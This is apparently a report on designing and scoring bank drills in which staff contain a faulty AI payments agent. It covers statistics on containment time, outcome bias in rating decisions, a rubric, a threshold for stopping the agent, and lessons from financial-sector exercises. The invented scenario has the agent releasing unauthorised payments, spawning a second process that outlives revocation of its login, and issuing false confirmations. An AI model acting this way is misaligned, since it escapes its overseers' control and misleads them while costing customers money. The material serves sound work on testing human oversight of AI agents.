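The median time is undefined if more than half the subjects have not reached the event by the end, as GraphPad's *Ambiguities in computing the median survival time* explains. *A randomised study on the comparative performance of German paramedics* plotted teams' times as Kaplan–Meier curves. Its scenario about obstructive lung disease had no median because fewer than half the teams completed 75 per cent of the required steps. A bank with a result like this should report that most teams did not contain the incident in the time allowed, which is the most important finding.

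The money lost can also understate how badly a team failed. The invented bank's scenario contains only 2,500 held payments, worth £12.5 million. If a team did nothing, the last payment would go out after 62.5 minutes and the loss would stop growing. That team would have lost only about £2 million more than the team that took 75 minutes, because the planners put no more payments in the queue.

### How the times can mislead

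Running the drill clock faster than real time makes staff look slow and inflates the loss. At three times normal speed, the interval between decision and action would appear to cost £3.6 million instead of £1.2 million. Evaluators can spot this distortion by comparing the results with those of a real-time drill. Calls and discussions take about three times as long on the faster clock, while steps whose duration exercise control sets, such as a simulated log search, take the usual time. Evaluators can convert the human steps back to real minutes, but this correction is rough because people may hurry when they know the clock is running fast.

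When participants know about a drill in advance, the early intervals come out too short. Signs of forewarning usually appear in the access logs. If the clerk normally opens the release report at about 11:00 but opens it at 09:15 on the day of the drill, she was probably checking for a problem. Another sign is that the on-call engineer logs in before anyone calls him.

Unannounced drills are the obvious remedy, and *GENESISS 2*, a review of simulations that hospitals run in their own wards, finds them better suited to measuring response times. But they are hard to organise. *Design of simulation-based medical education* reports that hospitals cancelled between 28 and 67 per cent of their unannounced simulations. Hospitals sometimes have to cancel when they have too many patients or too few staff, and a bank would probably cancel for similar reasons. This would introduce another bias, because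 the drills that went ahead would tend to fall on quiet days with everyone present and make the bank look faster than it usually is.

A compromise is to announce the programme but not the date. In *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation*, staff learned from monthly emails that unannounced drills would take place around the hospital to assess the system, not individuals. The invented bank could tell its payments staff to expect a drill in the next three months. They might be more alert for the first week, but few people stay that alert for three months.

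Small samples are harder to fix because drills are expensive. With eight teams, the interval from the second-fastest result to the second-slowest has about a 93 per cent chance of containing the true median, if the teams are typical of the bank. Here it runs from 52 minutes to beyond the 120-minute cut-off. *Simulation as a New Tool to Establish Benchmark Outcome Measures in Obstetrics* timed twelve hospital teams and still reported large confidence intervals. Its medians also left out teams that never performed the action being timed.

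Small samples are especially misleading when a bank claims to have improved. Suppose four of the eight runs took place last year, with times of 52 and 110 minutes and two failures, and the other four this year, with times of 38, 61, 75 and 90 minutes. If each failure counts as 120 minutes, the mean falls from 100.5 minutes to 66. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, in ten of the 70 ways to divide these results evenly between two years, or one in seven. The drop is therefore weak evidence that, for example, a new monitoring tool helped. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report by Davidovič published on Google's engineering site, uses simulated data to make a similar point about real computer incidents, and finds average recovery times poorly suited to making decisions or spotting trends.

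Reshuffling the results in this way is a good check on any claimed improvement. A bank can also compare whole Kaplan–Meier curves with a log-rank test, which works even when most teams fail. It should decide in advance which comparison matters, because a bank that tests every interval in every drill will sooner or later find one that seems to have improved. *Impact of collective orientation on the quality of teamwork* tested whether emergency medical teams whose members were more inclined towards teamwork completed key steps sooner. It ran the test four times, across two scenarios and two levels of completion, and found a statistically significant difference once.

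The easiest way to cheat on containment time is to shut everything down by reflex. A team that knows the bank will judge it on this measure can isolate the agents' whole platform at the first unusual reading on the dashboard. In the invented drill, it could do this at 09:09, a minute before the agent creates its second process. The team would record nine minutes and a loss of £1.8 million, easily the best result, without having understood the incident. In a 2025 talk, De Vesine and Luck of the software company Datadog warned engineers that mean recovery time creates similar perverse incentives when managers use it to judge success and reward staff.

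The time stamps and access logs reveal the team's habit of ordering a shutdown without investigating first. The team recognises the incident and decides on a shutdown in the same minute, and nobody opens the release report or the agent's own log before giving the order. The team also orders a shutdown in a drill where a bad data file is the cause, which is stronger evidence of the habit. Evaluators then need to score the mistaken shutdown as well as the fast one.

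## Judging the quality of decisions

In two drills, the number of held payments falls unusually fast, once because of the repair agent and once because of a bad data file. In both, a team that shuts down the agents' platform at 09:09 knows only about the fall. If an assessor praises the shutdown in one drill and criticises it in the other, the difference reflects only the cause the planners chose.

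### Why outcomes mislead

Outcome bias is the mistake of judging a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same in both versions. Across seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome added 0.70 points to the rating.

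The researchers later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, though all seven had rated the successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but none of them had. Telling assessors to disregard how a drill ended therefore probably won't keep the outcome from affecting their scores.

Many of the students remembered their answer to the other version of a case and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it is. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online and showed each person only one ending. The gap was larger this time, roughly one standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary).

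The outcome of the option not chosen also affects how people rate a decision. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have won. A duty manager who stops an agent and then learns that it was working properly can likewise expect a lower rating.

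The participants were students and online volunteers reading short cases, and experienced assessors might do better. The effect may also depend on the kind of judgement. A preprint, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, failed to reproduce an earlier finding that outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Assessors of a real incident often lack that knowledge. In a drill, the log records who received which facts and when, so assessors have much less need to infer what people knew from the outcome.

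For each decision, the invented bank gives its assessors a file that ends at the minute somebody made the decision. They write down a rating and a reason before they see the ground truth. Observers of the whole drill already know how it ended, so at least one assessor should not have been there. HSEEP's manual tells evaluators to ask whether the consequences of a decision were positive, negative or neutral. That question helps identify what to repair, but assessors should answer it after they have rated the decision.

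### A rubric for five decisions

Most drills about an AI agent involve at least five decisions worth rating: what is wrong, whether and how to stop the agent, how to keep the service going, whom to tell, and when to restart. The example of the invented bank describes three rating levels for each.

| Decision | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | Settles on a cause without making a quick check that could rule it out | Lists the likely causes and checks the easiest first | Also pools what different staff know and says how sure it is |
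| Stopping | Leaves the agent running when a cheap, reversible step is available, or stops far more than the evidence justifies | Chooses a stop that works against the likely causes | Also says what the stop will break and looks for what it leaves running |
| Fallback | Assumes the clerks will cope | Moves staff to manual repair and works out how long the bank has | Also puts urgent payments first and corrects the estimate after an hour |
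| Notification | Misses a deadline it could have met, or presents a guess as fact | Reports on time and says what it doesn't know | Also checks its figures against a second source |
| Restart | Restarts because the queue is long | Establishes the cause, the search for leftovers and the first day's limits in writing | Also agrees what would make it stop the agent again |

In the drill, the security analyst's diagnosis was unacceptable because he suspended the clerk with the new laptop without ringing first. The duty manager's decision at 09:41 to stop the agent was acceptable but not strong, because nobody looked for a second process until the dashboard showed payments were still going out.

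A decision not to act is easy to miss because it leaves no time stamp. At 09:30 nobody had paused the agent, although the on-call engineer could have done so without asking anyone. To catch such decisions, observers can note at fixed times, perhaps every ten minutes, what the team is choosing to leave running and why.

Suppose the head of payments restarts the agent at 14:50, with about 2,000 payments in the queue, although nobody can explain the false confirmations. The agent then works perfectly for the rest of the day. The restart is still unacceptable under the rubric, though without the rubric it would probably be reported as a success.

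### How HSEEP's ratings differ

The American programme rates capabilities, such as an organisation's ability to communicate in an emergency. It is still in use. In June 2026 FEMA, the US emergency management agency, proposed extending the approval for the programme's standard forms (Federal Register, 2026).

The report template, HSEEP's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), has four ratings. "Performed without challenges" (P) means participants achieved the objective without harming other activities, adding to safety risks or breaking plans, rules or laws. "Performed with some challenges" (S) means the same, except that evaluators saw ways to do it better. "Performed with major challenges" (M) means participants achieved the objective but harmed other activities, added to safety risks or broke a plan, rule or law. "Unable to be performed" (U) means they didn't achieve the objective.

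All four ratings depend on what happened. If the invented bank's objective was to cut off the agent's login, the bank succeeded but halted the accounting job, so the rating is M. If the objective was to stop all unauthorised releases within an hour of onset, the rating is U, because the releases continued until 10:15. The duty manager's choice at 09:41 was the same in both cases.

HSEEP's targets are still useful because a bank also needs a precise test of whether it can stop an agent, however sensibly its staff behave. Under the HSEEP manual, each target has a task, a size and a time limit, so the bank might write "stop all unauthorised releases by one agent within 20 minutes of the first signal". If the bank misses this target even though every decision was acceptable, it probably needs better tools or lower limits, and criticising the duty manager won't help.

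### A rule for stopping without proof

Under the rubric, it is unacceptable to stop far more than the evidence justifies, but the rubric doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. A simple calculation gives a starting point. Suppose that an engineer can establish within 15 minutes whether the agent is acting outside its authority. If it is, the firm loses £0.2 million for each minute it waits. Revoking the agent's login for those 15 minutes costs £0.6 million in late payments and halted accounting work, whether or not the agent is at fault.

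If *p* is the chance that the agent is out of bounds, waiting has an expected cost of *p* × 15 × £0.2 million, or £3 million × *p*. Stopping is better when

*p* > *C* / (*h* × *t*) = 0.6 / (0.2 × 15) = 20%

where *C* is the cost of stopping, *h* is the loss per minute and *t* is the wait in minutes. The duty manager can therefore be fairly sure that the agent is innocent, and still be right to stop it.

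The rule assumes that the stop works immediately, that waiting settles the question, that the rate of loss is known and steady, and that the bank cares only about average cost. Changing these assumptions can change the threshold substantially.

| Assumption | Calculation | Stop if the chance exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 0.6 / 3.0 | 20% |
| Any stop costs a one-off £0.6m, and the bank will have to stop a faulty agent sooner or later | 0.6 / 3.6 | 17% |
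| The same one-off cost, but the answer is two minutes away | 0.6 / 1.0 | 60% |
| A second process survives the stop and keeps losing £0.04m a minute | 0.6 / 2.4 | 25% |
| The bank expects to recover half the money | 0.6 / 1.5 | 40% |

The rule also compares only two options. If pausing the agent for 15 minutes costs £60,000 and would work as well as revoking the login, the threshold for a pause is 2 per cent. A duty manager who puts the chance at 15 per cent should therefore pause the agent rather than revoke the login or do nothing.

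The calculation fails when the harm isn't gradual, as when an agent sends out a customer file. It also fails when a loss could bankrupt the bank, because no sensible board would treat a one-in-five chance of ruin as equivalent to losing a fifth of the bank's value. It is a poor guide to whether to stop a shared platform if other banks would bear costs that the £0.6 million leaves out.

People tend to approve of waiting for more information even when no answer could change the decision. Baron and Hershey described a patient with a 5 per cent chance of cancer, whose doctor would treat her only if the chance reached 20 per cent. An X-ray would detect 80 per cent of cancers but also give a false alarm in 20 per cent of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the chance only to about 17 per cent, so the X-ray couldn't affect the treatment. On the scale from −30 to 30, people still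 rated the decision to order it about 14 on average, and the decision to skip it about −5.

Assessors may reward pointless investigation in the same way. By 09:34 the invented bank's team knew enough to revoke the shared login, which would have worked against every cause that fitted the evidence. The team argued about the cause for another seven minutes, which cost £1.4 million. The argument may have looked careful, but settling it would not have changed the right decision.

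### Scoring stated probabilities

The stopping rule requires an estimate of probability, and a drill can test how good those estimates are. At fixed times, an observer asks the duty manager to divide 100 per cent among several possible causes, such as the agent, a data file, a clerk and an intruder, because asking only about the agent would reveal the answer.

The Brier score measures how far such estimates were from the truth. For estimates of whether the agent was at fault, it is

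*B* = the average of (*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the agent was at fault and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better. Somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose two duty managers do the same five drills, and the agent is at fault in the first, second and fourth. One manager gives probabilities of 80, 70, 60, 80 and 30 per cent that the agent is at fault. The other gives 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0. Both favour the wrong answer only in the third drill. The cautious manager scores 0.124 and the confident one 0.2, because being certain and wrong adds a full point to the total before averaging.

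Nobody can expect to improve this score by exaggerating. A manager who believes the chance is 30 per cent expects to score 0.21 if she reports 30 per cent, 0.3 if she reports zero and 0.7 if she reports 100 per cent.

The Brier score does depend on outcomes, but Baron and Hershey accept using outcomes to learn about probabilities from a series of similar cases. A single estimate proves very little, because an event given a 20 per cent chance should still happen about one time in five. The bank therefore needs dozens of estimates to assess anyone's judgement. Planners also choose how often the agent is at fault. If it is at fault in four drills out of five, a manager who has noticed the pattern can say 80 per cent every time and average 0.16 without looking at any evidence.

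Even when there are too few estimates to score, they help an assessor tell a poor belief from a poor choice. If the duty manager says at 09:28 that there is a 15 per cent chance the agent is at fault, the assessor can ask whether that was reasonable given that nobody had yet rung the clerk about the laptop. If she says 40 per cent and leaves the agent running, her estimate may be reasonable, but her choice doesn't follow from it.

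### Checking the assessors

Even with a good rubric, assessors will disagree. The invented bank sent its first report to the regulators on time and admitted that it didn't know the cause, but the report left out a quarter of the payments. One assessor might call that acceptable, while another might say that the bank presented a guess as fact.

To find out how often this happens, two assessors independently rate the same 20 decisions. For this check, "strong" counts as acceptable.

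| | B: acceptable | B: unacceptable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: acceptable | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| A: unacceptable | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

They agree on 15 of the 20, or 75 per cent. But two people who rated at random would also agree fairly often. Assessor A accepts 60 per cent of decisions and B accepts 55 per cent. By chance alone, both would accept 33 per cent (0.60 × 0.55) and both would reject 18 per cent (0.40 × 0.45), which makes 51 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

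*κ* = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, 0.49 is moderate agreement, though the rule's boundaries are arbitrary. With only 20 decisions, the data are compatible with a kappa anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every decision gets the same rating. If both assessors accept the same 18 of the 20 decisions and each accepts a different one of the other two, they agree 90 per cent of the time, yet kappa is about −0.05. The bank should therefore publish the table along with kappa.

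Raw percentages can also overstate agreement. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports agreement of 88.3 to 99.6 per cent when a second researcher applied the study's codes to two interview transcripts. When most codes don't fit most passages, two readers can agree often just by leaving them blank.

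The five disputed decisions are the most useful part of the check. The assessors should explain their reasons to each other, and often one of them will have used a fact the team didn't have. If the rubric's wording caused the dispute, the bank should rewrite it and repeat the check with new decisions.

Agreement between assessors doesn't show that they are right. If both know that the restart at 14:50 went well, both may accept it for that reason, and this outcome bias will then raise their kappa. The bank can test for this with Aiyer and colleagues' design, giving half the assessors a version of the file in which the outcome is good and the other half a version in which it is bad, then comparing their ratings of the same decision.

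### One score or several

Executives often want a single number. It is easy to track from one drill to the next, and it prevents a manager with five ratings from mentioning only the best. The bank must also choose how to weight the ratings, which means stating openly how much a sound restart matters compared with a prompt report.

Some standard tools already combine ratings. HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2023) uses ratings of separate targets to reach one final rating for the capability. TRB's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026), from the US Transportation Research Board, has a similar form. Immersive Labs' *After Action Reports*, a help page for a commercial exercise platform, describes an "overall score" that is an average of decision scores for some exercises.

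One objection to weighted scoring is that the choice of weights can determine who gets the highest score. In the scheme used here, an unacceptable decision scores 0, an acceptable one 1 and a strong one 2.

| | Day team | Night team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 1 |
| Stopping | 2 | 1 |
| Fallback | 2 | 1 |
| Notification | 1 | 1 |
| Restart | 0 | 2 |
| Total, equal weights | 7 | 6 |
| Total, restart counted twice | 7 | 8 |

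The day team wins with equal weights and loses if the restart counts double. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong. Adding up the levels also assumes that going from unacceptable to acceptable is worth as much as going from acceptable to strong, which is hard to believe when the unacceptable decision restarts a faulty agent.

A profile avoids these problems by showing all five ratings and leaving the reader to weigh them. *Combining performance and outcome indicators can be used in a standardized way* is a precedent from disaster medicine. It covered two full-scale aircraft exercises with the same set-up, in 2008 and 2010. Evaluators with the same training recorded how participants performed separately from what would have happened to patients, so the researchers could compare the exercises on both. But a profile doesn't show whether a team is good enough, and a busy executive may average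 the five ratings anyway.

If the bank sets a minimum standard of an acceptable rating for every decision, the night team passes and the day team fails, whatever the weights. But one disputed rating can then decide the result. If assessors disagree on a quarter of decisions, and their disagreements are independent, they will disagree on at least one of a team's five decisions about 76 per cent of the time. Teams may also aim only for the minimum.

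For most banks, the best compromise seems to be a profile of separate scores, with minimum standards for stopping and restarting. A third assessor would settle disputes about those two scores. A bank that still wants a total score should fix the weights before the drill, when nobody knows which team they will favour.

### Whether scores predict real performance

Drill scores would be more useful if teams that did well in drills also did well in real incidents. There is little research on this, and most of it concerns public health and emergency services. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, call the effect of exercises on real emergencies an "underdeveloped area of research". They reviewed 15 studies of how to run exercises well, and only six reported enough detail to meet more than half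 of the quality criteria.

The study by Skryabina and colleagues comes closest to a real test. In March 2017, health workers in Manchester held a tabletop exercise and a real-time simulation of attacks with many casualties. Two months later, a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The researchers surveyed staff who had responded to that year's attacks, received 86 replies (79 about Manchester) and interviewed 21 people. Staff who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared, and often said they knew the plans and had recently practised something similar.

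The study gives some reason to think that recent practice helps, but its main measures were how staff felt about their training, their roles and their own and their organisation's performance. The researchers therefore go too far in calling the results "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. People who attend exercises may also differ from those who don't. The study didn't compare exercise scores with later performance, so it can't show that a high-scoring team would have done better.

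Other evidence has the same weakness of relying on self-reports. In *Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments*, 17 participants rated their own abilities an average of 34.8 percentage points higher after a field exercise. According to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, countries that had held joint exercises reported that these improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. Participants in the exercises it describes rated them lowest for identifying key gaps, which is the main thing a bank would want from a drill.

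Judging the quality of decisions is difficult partly because large emergencies are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out that this limits how much researchers can use statistics to find out what predicts a good response. No published study appears to have compared drill scores with real incidents for AI agents in banks.

Banks may find out sooner than disaster researchers whether performance in drills predicts performance in real incidents, because small incidents with agents are likely to be far more common than bombings. If the invented bank's staff pause an agent 30 times a year, assessors can rate those decisions with the same rubric and compare the ratings with each team's drill scores. Even a clear link would leave some doubt about how teams would handle a major incident, since a team that calmly handles one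 duplicate payment may not be as calm when £200,000 is leaving the bank every minute.

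## What supervisors learn from the results

A supervisor who watches the invented bank's drill learns how one team handled one simulated incident. The supervisor needs results from many firms to draw conclusions about the financial sector. Without published results from drills about firms' own AI agents, the best available evidence comes from exercises on cyberattacks and supplier failures.

### What the published exercises found

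On 9 November 2018, 29 of Britain's most important financial firms and market infrastructures (the companies that run payment, clearing and settlement systems) took part in SIMEX, a sector-wide simulation. The scenario was a worsening cyberattack that disrupted markets for several simulated days. Participants discussed the damage on conference calls. Afterwards, each wrote down how it would respond to a long outage at one very large international bank.

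The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) found that firms coordinated well on strategy but less well on operations. Firms varied widely in their willingness to suspend services when they had reason to doubt the integrity of their systems, and the Bank warned that these differences could seriously affect markets and the wider economy. Firms also couldn't easily take over a paralysed bank's work because banks store data in different ways. Communication went better, and participants agreed on joint public statements in under an hour.

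The Bank of England's 2024 cyber stress test was a desk exercise for providers and users of wholesale services. The scenario disrupted firms' connection to the system that settles trades in government debt. According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, participants were good at modelling scenarios but didn't fully understand how a disruption could threaten financial stability.

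Some participants chose to process no transactions during the disruption. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, some firms thought that processing a few payments would make it harder to reconcile their records later, and some believed that the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) rules on treating customers fairly stopped them from putting urgent payments first. The FCA replied that giving priority to payments that protect financial stability is unlikely to break those rules. It thought a firm was more likely to break them by "rigidly processing payments in the order they were submitted", without considering the wider effect on customers.

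The test also showed that the people who first hear about a problem, such as customer relationship managers, may not know their firm's emergency procedures. Firms that might disconnect from a damaged system also needed to do more work on when to disconnect, how to reconnect, and whether they could keep a reduced connection in the meantime.

SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade association, ran the Quantum Dawn VII drill on 14–16 November 2023. More than 1,000 people from over 170 financial institutions in more than 20 countries took part. In the scenario, firms used a fictional supplier, Mammoth CTP, to trade US government debt and to borrow against it. Mammoth went offline on the first day, and participants spent the next two days discussing recovery and reconnection.

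*SIFMA’s Quantum Dawn VII After-Action Report*, by Protiviti, the consultancy that analysed the feedback, gives the results of polls held during the exercise. Three-quarters of participants said they had already lost a critical supplier. Ninety-eight per cent of firms had plans for such a loss, and 80 per cent said their plans could cope with an outage of 24 hours or more.

These figures measure respondents' confidence, which is weaker evidence than a test of the plans would be. The answers were anonymous, and about 62 per cent of respondents worked in information security, business resilience or crisis management, so many were judging their own work. The 24-hour threshold is also low. Protiviti notes that recovery from ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays, can take days or weeks. A firm whose plan runs out on the second day could therefore still count among the 80 per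 cent.

The successor exercise, in November 2025, combined a hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a market infrastructure and a cyberattack by a foreign state. According to SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* (2026), firms still needed to include disconnection and reconnection in their plans and practise both. Participants discussed AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, but the published scenario didn't include a firm's own AI agent.

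As of late November 2026, there appear to be no published findings from Britain's two exercises on the loss of a cloud provider. SIMEX 26 took place in October, and its organisers plan a post-exercise report for industry. The Bank of England expects to publish findings from the stress test, CORST 26, in summer 2027. Because the two exercises share a scenario, supervisors may be able to compare what firms did in real time in SIMEX 26 with what they said they would do in the desk-based stress test.

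CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) offers findings from an American cloud exercise, but it is a poor substitute for results from AI incident drills in financial firms. The scenario was about badly configured cloud resources, and the simulated attack mainly hit food and agriculture.

### What carries over to AI agents

Participants in SIMEX all faced the same attack but disagreed about when to suspend services, a finding that applies well to AI incidents. In the invented bank's drill, staff also had to decide whether to halt a service that was still running but they could no longer trust. If five banks found that their repair agents shared a faulty model, one might halt all its payments while another waited for proof, and each would have to deal with the effects of the other's choice.

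The FCA's view on the order of payments also applies, and it reveals a weakness in the invented bank's plan. With 600 payments to repair each hour and clerks repairing the oldest 200, the bank has six hours before the longest wait reaches its four-hour tolerance. Now suppose that 50 of the payments arriving each hour are urgent, such as wages, and that clerks repair these at once. That leaves 150 repairs an hour for the other 550 payments. After *T* hours, the clerks will have worked through the ordinary payments that arrived in the first 150*T*/550 hours, so the longest wait is

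*T* − (150/550)*T* = (8/11)*T*

This reaches four hours when *T* is 5.5. Putting wages first therefore moves the bank's deadline from 15:47 to 15:17. The bank should probably accept the earlier deadline, but needs to know about it before the incident.

The call handler who told the letting agent that her hold had expired closely resembles the relationship managers in the 2024 test. A firm that runs AI agents should make sure its call handlers know where to send a complaint about a payment that nobody authorised.

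In a 2026 speech, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the 2022 cyber stress test had taught the Bank about measures such as providing credit so that customers can keep buying things during a disruption. The invented bank could lend the letting agent £6,200 while it tries to recover her money, even if nobody knows why the AI agent released the payment.

Quantum Dawn's lessons apply most directly when a provider withdraws a model. A plan for losing a supplier should help with that, though Protiviti's figures don't show how many firms' plans cover AI models. The invented bank's six hours of manual repair would leave it outside the 80 per cent who said they could cope with a day. A plan for losing a supplier is less useful if the model stays online and makes bad decisions, because the bank then has to notice the problem and decide to disconnect.

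This difference limits what these exercises can show about AI agents. Quantum Dawn's participants knew by the end of the first day that Mammoth was offline, and the British stress tests assume that preventive controls have already failed. Neither exercise measures how long staff take to notice an agent misusing a valid login while the service appears to be working normally.

A response time that is good in these exercises may be too slow for an agent incident. Issuing a joint public statement in under an hour is quick, but the fictional bank's agent can release 2,400 payments in an hour.

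Reconnection may also be harder after an agent incident than after a cyberattack. Other firms want assurance after a cyberattack that the intruder is gone, but after an agent incident they would also want to know what stops the agent from doing the same thing when it restarts.

### From a result to a rule

Firms usually learn of a finding before supervisors do. SIMEX's organisers leave each participant to manage its own lessons, and their public report contained no action plans for individual firms. Supervisors are more closely involved after CBEST's live tests. Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms should rank the weaknesses testers find by risk and give each repair an owner and a deadline.

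Organisers then write an after-action report or publish a summary of anonymised themes. The Bank of England and the other British regulators publish themes from CBEST every year. Publication can be slow. The report on SIMEX 2018 appeared more than ten months after the exercise, and a bank might replace its agent's model more than once in that time.

After publishing the 2024 findings, the authorities relaxed the confidentiality rules and encouraged participants to share their experience with customers, industry groups and their home regulators. A firm can explain a mistake to its peers in far more detail than the authorities can in a thematic letter. The letter also included planning tools that firms could adapt to other services.

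Some findings have led to changes outside the firms that took part.

| Exercise | Finding | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIMEX 2016 | Firms needed to coordinate their public messages better | SIMEX 2018 participants agreed on statements in under an hour |
| SIMEX 2018 | Firms differed on when to suspend a service | The authorities and industry planned guidelines on controlled suspension |
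| 2022 cyber stress test | Trying to recover by the end of the day can do more harm than waiting | The Financial Policy Committee revised its impact tolerance for payments |
| 2024 cyber stress test | Some firms thought fairness rules stopped them from putting urgent payments first | The FCA said that this was unlikely to break the rules |
| 2024 cyber stress test | Firms needed to understand disconnection better | The industry published guidance with the Bank's help |

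The FCA's clarification is the most impressive result because it removed an obstacle for every firm, including those that had never taken part. It was also unusually easy, because the regulator only had to explain an existing rule. By contrast, a common data format that would let one bank take over another's payments could take years.

Supervisors can find out whether a remedy worked by repeating the test. SIMEX 2018 partly repeated the 2016 exercise, and its organisers concluded that firms had made the improvements to their communications. This is encouraging, although a different scenario could explain some of the difference. According to HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)*, finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G7 countries also met in May 2026 to test improvements they had identified in earlier simulations.

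### The consultation on cyber risk

On 19 November 2026, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA published draft guidance on managing cyber risk, open for comment until 26 February 2027. Among other things, the regulators would expect firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch without relying on backups that attackers may have compromised, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*.

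The draft explains how existing rules apply to cyber risk and adds no new ones, but it could still change what firms do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) reports that the regulators expect firms to review their arrangements and fix any gaps. Firms would also have to use the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of outcomes and indicators, to judge how mature their defences are.

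It isn't clear whether any exercise shaped the draft. LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow* says the regulators drew on "lessons from supervisory experience", which could refer to almost any supervisory work. ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* gives the clearest link, connecting the draft to a 2025 review of CBEST tests in which poor detection was a common weakness. Nobody appears to have traced a particular proposal to SIMEX or to the Bank's stress tests.

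The proposal about rebuilding systems resembles one Breeden had made in October. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reports that she wanted banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, which relies on systems entirely independent of a bank's main technology. She argued that banks can no longer assume they will keep AI-enabled attackers out. She didn't attribute the idea to an exercise.

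In October 2025, the same regulators had already described effective ways to respond to and recover from cyberattacks, drawing mostly on large and complex firms. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the most mature firms had considered adding measures of value and volume to their impact tolerances.

In its commentary on the draft now under consultation, A&O Shearman points out that revoking credentials or taking systems offline to contain an attack may push a service outside its impact tolerance, with regulatory consequences. A bank that has measured this effect in a drill could submit its figures to the consultation and ask how the regulators would treat a breach of tolerance caused by containment. However, the regulators published their practices on AI and quantum computing separately, and those are not open to formal consultation.

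### Pass marks and publication

CORST has no pass mark, and the Bank doesn't publish how each participant performed. Some people will find this too lenient. If a supervisor required every bank to contain a faulty agent within an hour and publicly named those that failed, executives would find money for a better kill switch, and customers could avoid a bank that had failed twice.

Banks would also prepare for the test itself. Practice is useful if it teaches staff how to stop an agent, but much less useful if they memorise one scenario. If supervisors test banks one after another, the later ones would probably have heard what happened in the earlier tests.

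A bank could also conceal its failures. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of containing the agent within an hour in each drill. If it runs four drills privately and shows the supervisor only the best result, it will have a success to report about 94 per cent of the time. The supervisor would then learn little from that success about how reliably the bank can contain the agent.

The authorities run exploratory tests mainly to understand the financial system as a whole, and for that purpose an honest account of a bad decision is more useful than a good score. A&O Shearman's *Bank of England System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Exercise* explains that, in a similar exercise for financial markets, the Bank was studying the effect on markets and not the resilience of individual participants.

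The 2022 test is perhaps the strongest argument against a pass mark. The Financial Policy Committee had said that the system should be able to make payments on the day they are due, though it accepted that trying to do so might sometimes do more harm than waiting. According to the Bank of England's letter, the test reinforced that view, and the committee later revised its tolerance. If the Bank had used the original deadline as a pass mark, it would have failed any firm that delayed payments for good reason.

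The 2024 test supports the same case. Some participants admitted they would process nothing, which helped uncover a misunderstanding that the FCA could correct. A pass mark would have given them a reason to claim they would keep paying. The committee member who gave the 2026 speech described capable staff inside firms who knew what to do in a crisis but held back for fear of blame. Firms may become just as cautious when their supervisor is marking them.

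There seems to be little published criticism of these tests on this point, but the same lesson keeps recurring. In 2018, firms disagreed about suspending services. Protiviti recommended clear criteria for disconnection after the 2023 exercise, the Bank raised disconnection again after its 2024 test, and SIFMA was still telling firms to practise it after 2025. These exercises had different participants and scenarios, so the repetition doesn't prove that anyone ignored the advice, but it suggests that pointing out a weakness may not be enough to get firms to fix it.

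Critics could also point to stress tests of banks' capital, the money available to absorb losses. Those tests do compare each bank with a minimum, and the Bank of England publishes named results for large banks. The committee member said that banks' resilience in the pandemic and other recent shocks showed the benefits of rebuilding capital and testing it regularly.

Capital is easier to grade than a drill, because two analysts with the same accounts and assumptions should arrive at nearly the same figure, whereas two drills at the same bank can produce very different containment times. A pass mark therefore seems reasonable for a test that produces the same result whoever runs it, such as whether revoking a login stops every process an agent has created. It is a poor way to judge a morning of human decisions. For those decisions, a supervisor could publish how many firms had each problem,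 without naming them, so that a bank can see whether its own results are unusual.

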